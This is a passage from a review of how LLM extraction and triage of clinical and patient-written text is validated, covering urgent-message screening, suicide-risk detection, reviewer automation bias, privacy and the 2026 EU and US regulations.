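Good scores on individual variables don't guarantee a usable dataset. A date that is wrong by a few days may count as a small error, but it can put events in the wrong order, as Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* points out. For instance, a patient might seem to have started treatment before being diagnosed.

Flatiron, a US company that builds research datasets from cancer patients' records, developed a framework called VALID in response. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. Researchers compare the model with expert abstractors on each variable, run automatic checks for contradictions and implausible values, and repeat known analyses to see whether the extracted data give similar results. They can also calculate scores separately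 for groups of patients to look for bias.

*A framework for evaluating performance of LLM-based extraction* (Seidl-Rathkopf, Schwarz and Viani, 2025) describes measuring human performance by having two experts independently abstract the same records, in this case from the UK and Germany. This gives reviewers a human score for the same variable and patients, which is much better than borrowing a general figure such as 6.57%.

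In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset*, Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied VALID to data on 373,524 patients. In test sets of 349 to 500 patients, the model's F1 was about 2% lower than the abstractors' for the initial diagnosis, the spread of the cancer and the dates of both. It was 0.5% lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Median survival in one group of treated patients was 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 months in the abstracted data, and in another group it was 15.8 and 15.9 months.

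These are good results, but the survival comparison is less demanding than it looks. A model could assign some patients to the wrong treatment group without changing the group's median survival much, especially if survival is similar in both groups. If the abstractors and the model misread the same records, repeating the analysis would reproduce the error. Flatiron's staff also wrote the prostate cancer study, and the company has an interest in showing its extracted data are reliable. An outside team with access to the records could test the data's reliability more convincingly.

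Automatic checks don't need human labels, which makes them attractive for forum posts. They could flag a 2019 post that reports a side effect of tirzepatide, because the drug was not yet on the market, or a record in which a symptom began before the first dose. But they can't catch mistakes that look plausible. Garza and colleagues note in their study of newborns that only someone who returns to the source will find these.

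### Choosing a comparison for each kind of variable

Different clinical variables call for different comparisons.

| Kind of variable | Example | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the text | Writer's age | Carefully checked labels and a fixed accuracy target |
| Inferred, with an answer outside the text | Undiagnosed or unnamed illness | Medical records, test results or synthetic texts with known answers |
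| Inferred under a codebook rule | Reason for taking a drug | Experts who apply the rule consistently |
| No single correct answer | Tone of a post | Several annotators and an alternative annotator test |
| Order of events | Symptom, then stopping the drug | Consistency checks and a second reading of the text |

Matching human annotators is too low a standard for extracting stated facts. A student with ninety seconds per post may overlook a stated age, but a model that also overlooks it has still made an error. The human baseline is most useful for tone and similar variables, because the researcher wants to measure people's judgments.

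It is hard to judge models against human annotators on variables that depend on a codebook, because the annotators may not agree on how to apply it. For example, until AskGLP1's annotators agree better on the reason for taking a drug, a model's agreement with either of them would mean almost nothing.

When a correct answer exists, the comparison should allow for the model being right and the annotators wrong. One way is to send every post they label differently to an expert who doesn't know which label came from the model. If they differ on 12% of 1,000 posts, the expert has 120 to read. As with disputes between annotators, the expert should also read a random sample of the other 880, in case the model and the annotators made the same mistakes.

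## Trials in clinical work and the dispute over high-stakes use

A model can be accurate enough for research but too inaccurate to sort a clinic's messages by urgency. Researchers who count side effects across a million posts can estimate the model's errors from a random sample and correct the total, but that doesn't help a patient whose urgent message the model marked as routine.

### What an error costs

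| Use | Cost of a missed item | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Research dataset | A percentage comes out too low, which researchers can often correct | A percentage comes out too high, which they can often correct |
| Drug-safety case report | One reaction goes unrecorded, though other patients may report the same one | An assessor investigates a reaction that never happened |
| Sorting messages by urgency | A patient waits too long for care | A clinician reads a routine message early |
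| Detecting suicide risk | Nobody offers help to someone in danger | Someone who is not in danger faces stigma or an unwanted intervention |

When a model screens clinical messages, missing an urgent case is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) therefore recommends counting missed urgent and emergency cases separately from overall accuracy. In suicide-risk screening, both kinds of error can do serious harm. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), which describes a suicide-risk classifier for Reddit posts, warns that false alarms can stigmatize users or trigger inappropriate action.

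Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 50 are urgent. A model with a recall of 0.90 finds 45 of them and misses five. If it also flags 10% of the other 9,950 messages, it raises 995 false alarms. Staff then have 1,040 flagged messages to read, and about one in 23 is urgent.

Negative predictive value, a common measure, barely reflects the five misses. It is the share of unflagged messages that are routine, which is 99.9% here and would still be 99.7% for a model that missed 25 of the 50 urgent messages.

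The effect on the five patients depends on how the clinic uses the model. If staff eventually read every message and the model only changes the order, the five wait their normal turn. If staff never open unflagged messages, nobody reads theirs. Reading flagged messages first would also let staff reach 45 urgent ones within the first 1,040, compared with about five if they read in order of arrival.

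### Urgent messages from real patients

Two studies of real messages reach very different conclusions about whether models can find the urgent ones.

The more favorable study, *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* by Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues, comes from an American epilepsy clinic. It tested six models on 503 messages that five neurologists had each labelled as urgent or not. On the 384 messages where the neurologists all agreed, five of the six models found every urgent one.

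The confidence intervals imply that the test included only 13 urgent messages. A model that misses one urgent message in ten would have about a 25% chance of finding all 13. The test also excluded the 119 messages on which the neurologists disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

When the team used the majority's label for all 503 messages, roughly 60 counted as urgent. GPT-5 apparently missed only one (recall 0.98), but it flagged about a fifth of the routine messages as urgent. GPT-OSS 20B, a model small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, had a recall of 0.57. In the easier test, its recall was 0.69 and its negative predictive value was 0.99, so a reader who saw only the negative predictive value would have had almost no indication that the model missed about three in ten urgent messages.

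Moura Junior and colleagues conclude that their results support deployment. But all the messages came from one specialist clinic, where urgent messages are often about a seizure or a drug reaction, and a model that detects these may not detect other emergencies.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested a wider range of dangers using 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged each message without seeing any model's answer, and 165 contained a hazard, such as worsening drug use, a problem in pregnancy or a possible heart condition. The researchers instructed the language models to put safety first and escalate when in doubt.

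| System | Hazards found, of 165 | False alarms, of 1,835 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
| Simple statistical classifier, usual setting | 160 | 1,665 |
| Same classifier, stricter setting | 141 | 1,317 |

The team's target for a system to work without a doctor was to find 80% of hazardous messages and correctly pass over 80% of the others. None of the systems reached it, alone or in hundreds of combinations. The physicians agreed well on which messages were hazardous (kappa 0.82), so ambiguity can't easily explain the failure.

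The same models did much better on 41 messages that physicians had written for testing. GPT-5.5 found 23 of the 27 hazards in them, and Claude found 22. When the team showed the models similar messages with their correct labels, both found all 27. On the real messages, such examples reduced the number of hazards GPT-5.5 found from 53 to 43 and the number Claude found from 49 to 36.

Basu and colleagues suggest that everyday language is part of the reason, since 59% of the real messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. That explanation is incomplete, because the scripted messages had more abbreviations and more unstated context. Physicians inventing an emergency may make it more obvious than patients do. The paper also reports a mean length of 28.4 words, but the median and quartiles it gives elsewhere would require a mean of at least 32, so one of these descriptions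 must be wrong or refer to a different set of messages.

*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a small model trained on generated messages classified urgency with an accuracy of 0.81, while a larger model given only instructions had a macro-F1 of 0.295. The test messages were also generated, so both scores are a weak guide to how the models would handle real messages.

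The most extensive evidence from live use comes from a language-processing tool that may not be a large language model. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes the tool, which Kaiser Permanente's medical group in Southern California has used since March 2023. Over two years and more than three million messages, it was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for patients' own ratings of urgency. The time to answer the most pressing messages fell from 22 hours to five.

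The medical group had also set up a central team of clinicians to handle messages, so the tool alone does not explain the faster replies. The group tuned the tool to miss fewer serious messages, accepting more false alarms as a result. TechTarget does not report how many serious messages the tool still missed.

Sorting patients by urgency also takes more than extracting the right facts. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models conversations between emergency nurses and patients, one part at a time. The models had to assign one of five urgency levels and could choose when to answer. Agreement with the correct level was measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. On 50 simulated conversations, the best model scored 0.295, while three clinicians each scored at least 0.887.

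The models could pick out warning signs from later in the conversation, but their answers depended mostly on the opening complaint. In the four models where the team could measure the probability given to the correct urgency level, it fell as the conversation went on. A language model wrote these conversations, but the team found the same reliance on the opening in 50 that clinicians had written. Even perfect extraction scores would not show that a model can judge urgency.

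### Suicide risk in posts and conversations

Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, sorted Reddit and Twitter posts into nine categories, including depression, stress and suicidal ideation. Their test set contained 2,000 posts labelled as suicidal ideation.

| System | Posts missed, of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with instructions only | 650 |
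| GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | 181 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 40 |
| Classifier combined with the fine-tuned model | 37 |

These labels came from the forum where a post appeared or from what its writer claimed, and no clinician assessed the writers. A trained classifier can score well by learning how people write in a particular forum, which a model given only instructions cannot learn. Each post also had only one label, so if GPT-4o-mini labelled a post from a suicide forum as depression, it counted as an error, even though the writer may well have been depressed.

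The drop from 650 misses to 37 is therefore weak evidence that the combined system would find more people at risk. Kallstenius and colleagues say the system must be tested on posts with clinical labels before it is used to support decisions. Its advantage over the word-frequency classifier, three posts in 2,000, could easily be due to chance.

*Beyond Simulations* examined 20,000 real sessions with a mental-health chatbot called Ash. A separate safety classifier was supposed to detect any mention of suicide or self-harm. To find its misses, the team had a language model examine each session four times. Clinicians then reviewed the sessions that the model had flagged at least three times but the classifier had not, and confirmed 80 misses.

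In the second batch of 10,000 sessions, the language model flagged 224. The classifier had also flagged 156 of these, and clinicians confirmed 35 of the other 68. Even if all 156 were real cases, the classifier missed 35 of 191, or 18%. The true share of missed cases could be higher, because nobody reviewed the sessions that neither program flagged.

The chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed sessions, and the other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. This result is a good reason to have more than one safeguard, though giving someone a helpline number does not ensure that they get help.

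Part of the difficulty is telling suicidal thoughts from other distress. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* found that GPT-4o mini separated the two well only after the researchers added eight labelled examples to the prompt. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* found suicide risk harder to detect than depression in patients' written self-descriptions. The best model given no examples would rank a patient at risk above one not at risk about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

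### What human review adds

Many proposals for clinical use rely on a person checking the model's output. Three trials tested such checks, but only the nursing-home trial used text close to everyday language.

In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, two residents, a fellow and a medical student each extracted data from the hospital records of 20 patients, ten unaided and ten by correcting MedGemma 3's suggestions. With the model's help, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. The typical saving of 5.27 minutes per patient would come to about 150 hours over the 1,716 patients in the hospital's database.

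The trial shows that reviewers did better with the model than without it, but not how much they improved on the model alone. The 89% accuracy after review and the model's own 69.3% cover different selections of variables, so the gap of about 20 points doesn't measure what review added. The model's figure is an average over 12 variables, three of which counted as 0% because the model extracted nothing. Its average on the other nine was about 92%.

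Reviewers also could not see values the model had missed, because the screen displayed only the values it had extracted. A clinic that reviews only flagged messages would have the same problem. In the example with 10,000 messages, reviewers could dismiss all 995 false alarms and still never see the five urgent messages the model missed.

In *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, Pilz, Gebert and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in two German nursing homes. The model extracted facts, such as a history of falls or use of a walking frame, from nurses' free-text notes, which are often in everyday language. A rule-based program then used these facts to recommend care.

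Nurses judged 219 of the model's entries and fully agreed with 167 (76%). They accepted the value but not the explanation for another 17, and rejected 35. Full agreement was 84% for mobility and daily life and 69% for medical history, where the notes were more often ambiguous or missing the information. The nurses corrected the errors before the program made its recommendations.

There were only 11 residents, and two nurses judged the entries for each, so the 219 judgments probably cover little more than a hundred distinct facts. The nurses also saw the model's answer before giving their own, so some of the 76% may reflect suggestions that seemed reasonable to them but that they would not have reached themselves.

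In the event-coding experiment, Gu and colleagues had experts record details of terrorist attacks from news reports, with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions cut recording time by 25%. Experts chose the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only about 40% of the time.

News reports usually make the country obvious, so the 92% isn't necessarily a sign of blind trust. Across all variables, experts accepted roughly 60% to 67% of the suggestions. When they worked without suggestions, their answers matched the model's more than 55% of the time. If the two figures are comparable, seeing the suggestion changed perhaps one answer in ten, and some changes may have been improvements.

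The experts also agreed with each other more when they had the suggestions, perhaps partly because they accepted the same wrong ones. A team that builds a reference standard this way cannot treat its annotators as independent.

### Why reviewers defer to a suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system is more reliable than they are. The strength of the effect depends on the task, the screen design and whether the person is accountable for the result.

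*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment that shows how strongly AI ratings can influence radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammogram cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

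The effect was much smaller among pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts changed their initial judgment to match the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right, so these changes slightly reduced accuracy overall.

Citing evidence for a model's advice may make physicians more likely to accept it even when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined how physicians responded to a model's advice with and without a supporting citation. With a citation, physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But physicians whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

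Participants judged whether a citation supported the answer, and those who already found the advice convincing may have been more generous about its sources, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The result is still a concern for extraction because many systems show the reviewer a quotation beside each value, and a wrong value can come with an accurate quotation.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 values wrong, and a reviewer working alone would have got all 100 right. If the reviewer rejects 92% of the wrong values, eight errors remain, compared with 65 if the reviewer rejects 35%. These rates come from physicians answering medical questions and may not hold for extraction, but they show why knowing that a clinician checks every value is not enough to judge how safe the process is.

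A team can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by planting some wrong suggestions, as the mammogram experiment did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. None of the three review trials did this. It would also help if reviewers recorded their own answers for a random sample before seeing the model's.

### Privacy and consent

People who write on a public forum are usually talking to other patients, and researchers rarely ask their permission. Kallstenius and colleagues did not need ethical approval under Swedish law because they used public posts that others had already collected and stripped of identifying details. They still chose not to quote any posts verbatim, which seems wise because anyone could search for a quoted sentence online and perhaps find its author.

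Studying posts in bulk is also less intrusive than acting on one of them. A person may accept researchers counting posts about suicidal thoughts but object to a program that identifies its writer as suicidal and alerts someone. An alert is useful only if someone can reach the writer, so it requires identifying information that researchers don't need to count posts.

US health privacy law gives messages to a clinic stronger protection than posts on public forums, because it binds clinics and the companies that process data for them but generally not the forums. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* reports that its team generated messages because it could not assemble a suitable collection of real, protected ones. Privacy rules can therefore leave a tool less well tested on the people it is meant to serve.

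Running a model locally keeps messages on a hospital's own computers and doesn't always mean missing more urgent ones. GPT-OSS 20B did poorly in the epilepsy study, but Llama 4 Scout, which also ran locally, found all 13 urgent messages in the easier test and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.

Removing personal details can also make it impossible to check whether a model works equally well for different groups. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* notes that its classifier can't be checked this way because the posts come without the writers' demographic details. Basu and colleagues could link messages to patients' sex and race because they had access to insurance records, under an ethics board's waiver of consent.

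### The case for deployment and the case against it

Supporters point to the amount of text that nobody reads in time. Patient messages in the US rose by 157% over pre-pandemic levels, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, and the increase has lasted. For drug safety, Guellil and colleagues make a similar argument about side effects that patients describe online but never report to a regulator.

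Low cost is another argument for using these models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 lung patients' clinic notes. Seven models were about as accurate as three specialists (96.2%) and cost from less than a tenth of a cent to 11 cents per question. Two of those seven were 91.1% and 88.0% accurate when they had to name the type of lung disease instead of answering yes or no.

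Those prices leave out the work of writing and testing the prompts. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) spent eight months with seven cancer research teams that wanted to extract data from patients' notes. The clinicians knew how to find the answers, but in 12 of 14 tasks they had trouble getting the model to apply the same judgment. For instance, they trusted some notes more than others but found this hard to explain in a prompt.

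Critics worry most about errors that nobody notices, such as the missed values listed among the limitations of the bowel disease study. The problem is worse when models are poor at declining to answer when they should, as in Matheson and colleagues' registry study.

Basu and colleagues found that good results on scripted messages did not carry over to Medicaid patients, which is the strongest evidence on untested populations. They still propose using the simple classifier at its stricter setting as a first screen, with clinicians reading everything it flags.

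That screen would send clinicians 73% of the messages and miss 24 of the 165 hazards. Staff who could read only a random 73% of the messages would miss about 45, so the screen would be an improvement for an overwhelmed clinic. A clinic that already reads every message promptly would save about a quarter of the reading but leave 24 patients at risk.

Responsibility for errors is also unsettled. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals* describes a study in which ten emergency physicians tried GPT-4 for writing clinical documents. Most supported using it for complex cases, but they raised concerns about liability. Extraction raises the same concern, because if a model records the wrong dose and a hurried nurse approves it, the nurse, the clinic and the developer could blame one another.

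### Rules in force in December 2026

The rules that apply to a model depend mainly on how people use its output. An academic study that counts side effects reported on Reddit is subject to data-protection and research-ethics rules but few AI-specific rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

A drug company that finds a side effect mentioned in a post must decide whether the post is a valid safety report. In the US, FDA guidance requires four items: an adverse event, a suspect drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. The EU's guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices have the same four requirements. Under them, a reporter is identifiable only if the company can verify that a real person exists, for example through a working contact address. Companies in the EU must regularly check the websites they run for possible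 reports and assess any they come across elsewhere.

Most posts in a collection such as AskGLP1's would fail this test because a username alone doesn't identify a reporter. They can suggest a pattern worth investigating, but they are not case reports. The rules may also discourage companies from searching forums they don't run, since each possible report they find creates more work.

The main international guidance on AI in drug safety is a 2025 report by Working Group XIV of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). It recommends matching the amount of human oversight to the risk, and covers validity, transparency, privacy, fairness and accountability. It applies to tasks such as processing case reports and looking for new side effects, but is not legally binding.

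The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI evidence covers models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug. It asks companies to assess how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The guidance would apply to data extracted from forums if a company used them to argue that a drug is safe, but not if a university team published them in a journal.

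Tools for sorting messages or detecting suicide risk may count as medical devices, depending on their intended use. US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. FDA guidance has treated time-critical decisions as a poor fit for the exemption, because a clinician may not have time to check the recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

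The EU's AI Act will impose duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as the triage of emergency patients. The amendment postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

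A clinic's message-sorting tool could fall into either group or neither, depending on what its maker says it is for. Existing EU law on medical devices and data protection applies in the meantime. When the oversight duties take effect, people overseeing a high-risk system will have to be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
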